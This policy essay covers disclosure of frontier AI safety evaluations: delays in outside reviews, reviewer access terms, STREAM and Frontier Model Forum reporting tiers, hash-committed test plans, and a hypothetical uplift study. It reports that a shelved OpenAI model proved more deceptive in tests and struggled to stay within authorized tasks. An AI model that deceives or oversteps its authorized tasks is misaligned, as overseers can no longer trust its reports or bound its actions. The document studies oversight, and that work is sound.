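Outside reviews add a further delay. METR's two reviews of the August report appeared 67 and 83 days after it, and by then Anthropic had published a system card for a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. Careful reviews take time, so a company that wants a timely one has to let reviewers start before it finishes the report.

Deadlines can also be too short to be useful. Anthropic's (2026) record of its policy changes includes a 2024 admission that it had completed a set of evaluations three days late. Anthropic extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six because the shorter one had encouraged rushed testing.

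### Models that never come out

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release the following month. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported the more specific findings that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks. In November, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

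Canceling the release protected customers, but a report would still have been useful because other developers use similar training methods and could run into the same problem. Demanding one may seem unfair to a company that did the right thing, and bad publicity might discourage the next company from shelving a model. But a report could also have helped readers evaluate the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November. OpenAI said that it scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. A comparison with the shelved model would have helped readers judge whether OpenAI had fixed the problem.

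Anthropic's account of Model 2 is a better precedent, but the company's policy would not necessarily cover a case like OpenAI's. The policy applies only to models that the company has released or uses internally, so it would not require a report on a model that Anthropic trained, found to be deceptive and shelved. A developer could fill this gap with a short notice stating when it canceled the release, which kinds of test the model failed and whether employees still use it. None of this would help an attacker, who has no access to the model.

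### What an outside reviewer may publish

The company usually decides how much of an outside review the public can read. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes four levels of disclosure for evaluators who work inside a company and have access similar to its employees': nothing, a statement that the review took place, a summary, and a detailed report.

Stating only that a review took place may be worse than publishing nothing. If Larkfield announced that experts had spent three weeks examining its safeguards, many readers would assume the experts had approved of them. A summary gives the findings and the limits on the reviewers' access, but not enough evidence for anyone to check the conclusions. The paper recommends detailed reports at least every three months. The developer could correct factual errors and redact narrowly defined kinds of sensitive information, but could not remove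 findings for being unfavorable. It would also have to publish its response to the reports' recommendations.

Some agreements may also contain an exit clause that lets the developer block publication of the findings but requires it to disclose the review's purpose and dates. This could persuade a nervous developer to allow a first review. The public would at least know that the developer had blocked the findings, and could draw its own conclusions.

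The terms of METR's reviews in 2026 varied a great deal:

| Review | What the reviewers could see | What the company could remove |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, with Redwood Research | Six days on site, without being able to query the model involved | Any nonpublic information beyond an agreed description of the review |
| Misalignment section of Anthropic's August report | The internal version of the report | Anything, including the whole review |
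| Pace of AI research at Anthropic | The private report, other internal data and staff interviews | Any nonpublic information, though METR could disclose that this had happened |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Tools and systems broadly like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Limited subjects, such as customer data and certain details of model architecture |

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) stated in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic redacted nothing from their review and that they changed none of their conclusions. But a reviewer who knows that the company can block a review may write more cautiously from the start, and readers can't tell whether this has happened.

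The newest arrangement is much better. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees office space and company hardware, and agreed that they could publish without its approval, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. The heavily redacted November study doesn't test these terms, because it came from an earlier agreement. A better test will come when the embedded team first wants to publish something Anthropic would rather keep private. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also promised independent evaluators employee-like access.

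### How much assurance a review gives

Two reviews can reach the same conclusion on very different evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lowest, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly assess a particular system. At the second, they see more private information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the risks of the company as a whole. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company.

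In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that no one had gone beyond the first level and that the top two were not yet feasible. They recommended the first level as a starting point for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. METR's embedded team may bring Anthropic closer to the second level, depending on how much of the company it examines. The misalignment review used only Anthropic's own report, so it could check the company's reasoning but not its facts.

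Such levels would help most when a review finds no serious problem. That finding is weak evidence if the reviewer read only one document, and much stronger if the reviewer chose which systems to inspect. Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to state their assumptions and expire when those assumptions no longer hold. METR did part of this when it limited its finding of low risk to Anthropic's models as of July 15.

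Several of the people who wrote the paper work for organizations that carry out such assessments, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in more assessments being done. The paper acknowledges the danger of poor audits and proposes a body that would oversee auditors and could withdraw their accreditation.

### Keeping reviewers independent

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its reviews, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. But AI companies give it free use of their models, which it needs for its research, and control its access to their internal data. A company could punish a harsh review by not inviting METR back.

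Longer access makes reviews more thorough, but evaluators who share an office with a company's staff for a year may come to see things as the staff do, or hope for a job there. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests rotating evaluators, requiring a waiting period before they can join a company they have assessed, and having colleagues who don't work on site check their findings. Bank supervisors and nuclear inspectors already follow some of these rules. These rules are harder to apply to AI because so few people have the expertise that excluding everyone with ties to the industry would leave hardly any reviewers.

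One-off reviews are easier for a company to manipulate, because it can invite reviewers when it expects good news. A fixed schedule removes that choice. Continuous access also lets evaluators look into a problem as soon as they hear of it, but it takes more of the company's time and exposes more of its secrets.

Reviewers also need somewhere to take a serious finding that the company ignores. They could go first to the employee responsible for safety, then to the board or an independent body such as Anthropic's trust, and finally to a government. METR placed one evaluator inside Anthropic for three weeks in March 2026. Anthropic quickly fixed some of the problems found, but METR's public report described no formal procedure to follow if Anthropic had refused. Reviewers would most need a right to go to the government when a company refuses to act, but companies are least likely to grant that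 right while reviews are voluntary.

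## Which parts of a frontier AI evaluation should be public?

Even when a company is open and lets an outside reviewer read everything, someone has to decide which parts of a dangerous-capability evaluation to publish. Two proposals from 2025 address this in detail. *STREAM (ChemBio)* is a standard for what developers should publish about their chemical and biological benchmarks. The Frontier Model Forum's reporting tiers sort the contents of a biological evaluation by who may read them.

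### A checklist and a set of tiers

STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups, which cover the threat model, how the testers built and marked the test, how they got the best performance out of the model, how the model scored, how people scored, and what the developer concluded. A report gets one point for fully meeting a criterion, half a point for meeting the minimum, and otherwise nothing. The points measure only the quality of the reporting, so a developer could get full marks for clearly describing a very bad test, although readers could then see its flaws.

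A developer does not lose points for withholding a hazardous detail if an independent party, such as a government AI institute, has seen it and provides a statement. That statement would be very useful to readers if it confirmed that the withheld results support the company's conclusion, but almost useless if it confirmed only that the party had seen the material.

The Forum has three tiers for sharing information: the public, trusted networks (such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers), and a private tier for those responsible for guarding against the model's risks. Developers should share information more widely only when they are highly confident that doing so will not create a hazard. For 8 of the 18 listed items, the right tier can depend on the evaluation's result.

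Under STREAM, a developer publishes a detail or gets an outsider to vouch for it, whereas under the tiers it can withhold the detail without anyone outside agreeing. This is not surprising, since the Forum's members are AI companies and most of the people who wrote STREAM work for groups that try to check companies' claims. But the tiers cover more kinds of test, including red-teaming and uplift studies, while the first version of STREAM covers only benchmarks, with some brief advice on uplift studies.

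### Ten parts of an evaluation

The table gives a judgment on each part, drawing on both proposals.

| Part | What outsiders gain | What an attacker gains | Who should see what the public can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | They learn which danger the test covers | Little from an outline, a lot from a full list of steps | Biosecurity experts and other developers |
| Threshold | They can check whether the developer moved it | Almost nothing | Nobody, because all of it should be public |
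| Headline result | They learn how worried to be | A reason to choose this model | Regulators, and companies that could block an attack |
| Comparison with experts | They can interpret the score | Almost nothing | A reviewer, for anything that identifies participants |
| Method | They can find mistakes | Little, unless the design shows which stages are hardest | Outside reviewers and other testers |
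| Test questions | They can judge difficulty and relevance | Possibly hazardous facts | Outside reviewers and government testers |
| How testers got the best performance | They can tell whether a low score is real | Techniques to copy | Outside reviewers |
| Weaknesses of safeguards | They learn how far to rely on the safeguards | More than from any other part | Whoever can fix them |
| Disagreement among assessors | They learn how firm the conclusion is | Almost nothing | A reviewer, for the assessors' names |
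| Decision | They can see whether it follows from the evidence | Almost nothing | Regulators, for details such as the names of early users |

An outline of a threat model can be short and still useful. STREAM requires it to state the type of attacker, the route to harm and the AI abilities that matter. Its invented example of an attacker is a small group with about $15,000 and no more than an undergraduate science degree. For the most destructive threats, the Forum would keep the full threat model mostly private, even from trusted experts.

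The threshold is the easiest part to publish. In another of STREAM's examples, a score below 60% would be strong evidence that a model lacks a dangerous skill, and the developer registers this rule with an outside party before the test. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from an international conference, says that rival companies may find it in their own interest to share carefully defined risk thresholds.

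A headline result should include the model's best performance as well as its average. If a model gives a usable answer to a dangerous question only 5% of the time, someone who asks 50 times has a 92% chance of getting at least one, though a novice may not recognize it. The Forum warns that a finding may be too sensitive to publish if it confirms a specific new biological threat.

A score means little without a comparison. According to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025), Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model mainly with earlier Gemini models. When the three researchers added human experts' scores from other sources, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and roughly matched them on the other three, though the experts had taken a harder version of one test. Readers also need to know how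 much time, help and incentive the experts had, because unmotivated experts make a model look more dangerous than it is.

Small choices of method can hide progress. OpenAI reported that its o3 model and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model had to pick one correct answer. SecureBio, which made the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model must pick every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Publishing the answer format wouldn't help an attacker. The detailed design of an uplift study is more sensitive, and the Forum would share it only within trusted networks or keep it private.

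Both proposals recommend publishing at least one sample question, with hazardous words removed. STREAM's example blacks out the pathogen and the laboratory steps but leaves enough to show how much detail a good answer needs. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 described a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons without giving a sample. Reed and colleagues point out that readers couldn't tell whether the questions tested factual recall or planning.

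The two proposals disagree most about how much to publish on the methods testers use to get the best performance out of a model, such as giving it extra tools, letting it try several times or training it further. In STREAM's invented example, extra software, more computing time and more attempts raise the average score from 47% to 64%. A reader who saw only the 47% would underestimate what a determined user could do with the model. STREAM therefore asks for a detailed public account, and many of the experts the Forum consulted agreed. Without enough consensus, however, the Forum put these details in its trusted tier and suggested publishing only general information, such as the hours spent. That seems a fair compromise if an outside reviewer also confirms that the testers tried hard enough.

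Readers need to know which safeguards were on during a test, because a model that refuses to answer can look like one that is unable to. They don't need the method for getting around a safeguard, so a developer can instead state how long its testers took and how often they succeeded. The Forum would share the method more widely after a fix, or after a preset period such as 12 months.

STREAM also asks developers to report disagreements among their assessors, how the conclusions affected the company's actions, and how long staff had to consider the results before release. For some past releases, staff had only days or hours. The Forum's tiers have no separate entries for disagreements or the company's response, perhaps because the tiers cover the evaluation itself rather than what a company does with it. Publishing either would not help an attacker, though assessors may speak more freely if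 the company publishes their arguments without their names.

### How real reports scored

Reed and colleagues graded the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of spring 2025. They counted 23 criteria after combining alternatives. Of these, 16 were at least partly met by one or more reports, including 8 that were fully met by one or more. No report even partly met the other 7.

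| Report | Criteria at least partly met, for its best-reported test |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 11 of 20 that applied |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

None of the reports gave a sample question, a full account of how testers got the best performance from the model, or a concrete statement of what evidence would have changed the conclusion. Security might partly explain the first two omissions, but it can't explain the third, because an attacker gains nothing from learning which score would have worried the company.

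The companies published these reports before STREAM existed. All three graders had helped write the standard, though they sent their assessments to the companies for comment. Reporting has probably changed since, but the exercise shows that companies could improve their reports a good deal just by copying one another. Other developers published even less. *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (July 2025), a comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, rated the biological and chemical reporting on Claude Opus 4 as highly detailed and listed none for DeepSeek's R1.

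A detailed report can still have a large gap. The Future of Life Institute's November edition noted that Anthropic focused on biology when it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and did not evaluate chemical risk.

### Tests that nobody reports

STREAM grades the tests that appear in a report, so it can't detect a test that a developer ran but left out. Suppose a model is right at a danger threshold, and each of five independent tests has a 50% chance of placing it below the threshold. A developer that runs all five has a 97% chance of getting at least one reassuring result, which it could publish alone.

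Researchers call selective reporting the file-drawer problem. *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) includes it in a checklist based on a review of 52 papers. Under the checklist, evaluators should explain how they deal with this risk and state whether they tested earlier versions of a model without reporting the results. The checklist also covers cryptographic commitments, such as a hash of an unpublished test plan. Anthropic publishes similar commitments for software flaws.

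Larkfield could make missing tests visible by writing a plan for each of five tests and publishing a hash of each plan before testing starts. Readers would then expect five results, or a reason for each missing one. When Larkfield later released a plan, anyone could check it against the hash to confirm that Larkfield had not changed the threshold after seeing the score. Larkfield should add a long random number to each document before hashing it. Otherwise, an outsider could guess a short text such as "the model passed", calculate its hash and look for a match.

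A hash proves only that a document hasn't changed, not that it is true or complete. Larkfield could still run a sixth test without registering it. An outside reviewer with access to the company's computer logs could look for unregistered tests, so hash commitments work best when combined with outside review.

Reuel and colleagues found that outsiders can check very little of what is public. They built a database of about 102,000 published results, mostly from ordinary tests of ability. About 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported results. Among 181 cases where several organizations had reported on the same measure, about half had scores that differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold. None of the 635 benchmarks had a link to a preregistered plan. The study didn't measure how often developers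 hide tests.

### How an AI model differs from a chemical plant

Publishing an AI test can ruin it, whereas a plant's worst-case scenario stays just as accurate after publication. Developers train models on text from the internet, which may include the test's questions and answers. Suppose a model can answer half of a 200-question test. If its successor is no more capable but has seen the answers to 60 of the questions, it will get those 60 right and half of the other 140, for a score of 65%. Evaluators couldn't tell from that score whether the successor was more capable or had memorized answers. Song and colleagues also want testers to keep evaluation materials secure so that developers can't game them. Reed and colleagues argue that publishing a single sample question preserves many of the benefits of a private test.

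Results also age much faster than a plant's scenario, which may be valid for as long as the plant's largest tank is in use. OpenAI warned in an August update on GPT-5.6 that readers should generally not compare its scores with those in earlier system cards, because its datasets, graders and tests change. The company had previously introduced harder tests of banned content because, according to its report on GPT-5.5 Instant, models were doing too well on the old ones. Those tests concern everyday safety rules, but tests of biological knowledge also become too easy. If a developer withholds a result for a year, the public may learn about a model that few people still use.

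Chemical companies assess their own plants, as AI developers assess their own models. But the Environmental Protection Agency prescribes most of the method for assessing a plant, so anyone who knows what the largest tank contains could repeat most of the calculation. AI developers usually choose the test, set the threshold and interpret the score themselves, so outsiders need more information about their methods than about a chemical company's.

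A developer can't recall a model that people have downloaded. Criticism of the risk assessment is therefore useful mainly before such a release, so the developer should publish the assessment while it can still change its plans. Developers normally forecast how much a model will improve with better tools and techniques over the next three to six months, but STREAM requires them to look 12 to 24 months ahead for a downloadable model. The Forum's 12-month limit on keeping weaknesses secret suits only a model that its developer can repair.

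Finally, unlike a report of a plant's toxic cloud, a report that a model is unusually good at biology may encourage rivals to catch up. It may also help a would-be attacker choose which model to use. The Forum recommends naming a tested model if it is already public, so that outside experts can help fix the problem, but advises against naming it if it has a weakness that could significantly increase biological risk. Many public models could fit both descriptions. A developer in that position could first warn the people able to help, then name the model once it has limited the danger.

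### Three positions

One argument for publishing nearly everything is that attackers can learn what a model does by using it, while a hospital or a legislator has only the report. Outsiders can also find mistakes in what is published, as they did in the American reactor studies, and AI testing is a much younger science. On this view, a developer should withhold only a few hazardous facts. But testers may spend months finding the most dangerous questions, and publishing those questions could help an attacker who might not find them alone.

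Others would give the full report only to a government. Officials, unlike the public, can compare it with secret intelligence about who is trying to build weapons, look for the same weakness at several companies, and perhaps stop a release. A company can also write more frankly if it doesn't have to worry about attackers or journalists reading the report. But nobody outside the government could tell whether it had acted on the report. Governments sometimes withhold alarming findings, as the Atomic Energy Commission did with its reactor study. People in other countries, who can use the same model, would have even less influence over that government.

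Under a third approach, the company publishes its conclusions and an independent auditor checks what the company removed. This keeps the few hazardous pages secret and makes it harder for a company to withhold embarrassing findings by citing security. But the public can check a conclusion only if the company publishes enough evidence with it, and a single auditor may be mistaken or too friendly to the company.

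Audited redaction is the best default for biological evaluations, as long as the published conclusions include the threshold, the uncertainty, the comparison with experts and any serious disagreement. The auditor must also be free to publish objections without the company's approval. If companies won't allow that, the case for publishing more of the evidence is much stronger. Nearly full publication is better for tests whose details wouldn't help anyone cause harm. Reporting only to governments and affected companies is better when an evaluation finds a working way around a safeguard that several developers use.

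### Larkfield's report in three versions

Suppose Larkfield plans to release its model on March 1, 2027. In its uplift study, 60 science graduates who had the model averaged 46 points out of 100 on the harmless written exercise, and 60 who used ordinary internet search averaged 38. The model therefore added 8 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 2 to 14. Twelve specialists averaged 71.

Before the study, Larkfield set 10 points as the threshold for meaningful help and published a hash of its plan. The interval includes 10, so the study doesn't show which side of the threshold the model is on. A careless summary would say the result was below the threshold. If the gap stayed at 8 points, Larkfield would need more than 1,000 participants to get the top of the interval below 10. Larkfield decided to treat the model as if it had crossed the threshold. It will offer the model only through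 its own service, with the filter on, and won't let people download it. Two of its seven assessors wanted to delay the release until Larkfield had run a larger study.

All three versions of the report include everything in the last two paragraphs. They differ in four places:

| Withheld from the public | Public version | Reviewer's version | Regulator's version | Date for reconsidering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
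| Way around the filter | Testers took 30 hours to find it, and Larkfield has since closed it | A demonstration, and evidence that the repair works | The full method, so that officials can warn other developers | May 30, 2027 |
| How staff got the best performance | Hours spent and general types of tool | Exact instructions, tools and logs | How much each technique raised the score | September 1, 2027 |
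| The exercise | One sample question with sensitive words removed | All the questions and the anonymous answers | The sample, and a right to read the rest at the reviewer's office | March 1, 2028 |
| Full threat model | A one-sentence outline | The stage that the exercise stands for, and why it matters | The whole threat model | March 1, 2028 |

The regulator's version explains how to get around the filter because officials can warn other companies, but they don't need a copy of every question. The reviewer needs the questions to judge whether the study was sound. In the public version, Larkfield marks each gap with its reason and date. The reviewer adds a signed statement that the withheld material supports the published result, that one redaction was made partly for commercial reasons, and that the study is too small to rule out meaningful help.

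By May 30, the other developers have fixed the same weakness in their filters. Larkfield describes it in general terms but withholds the exact wording, because it still works on some models that people have downloaded. It sets a new date a year later. On September 1 it publishes most of its techniques for getting the best performance, since two rivals have already described similar ones.

By March 2028, new models score almost full marks on the exercise, so keeping the questions secret no longer protects a useful test. Larkfield publishes all of them except three that the reviewer thinks would reveal too much about the dangerous task. The full threat model is as hazardous as it was a year earlier, so Larkfield keeps it secret, explains why, and sets the next review for March 1, 2029.
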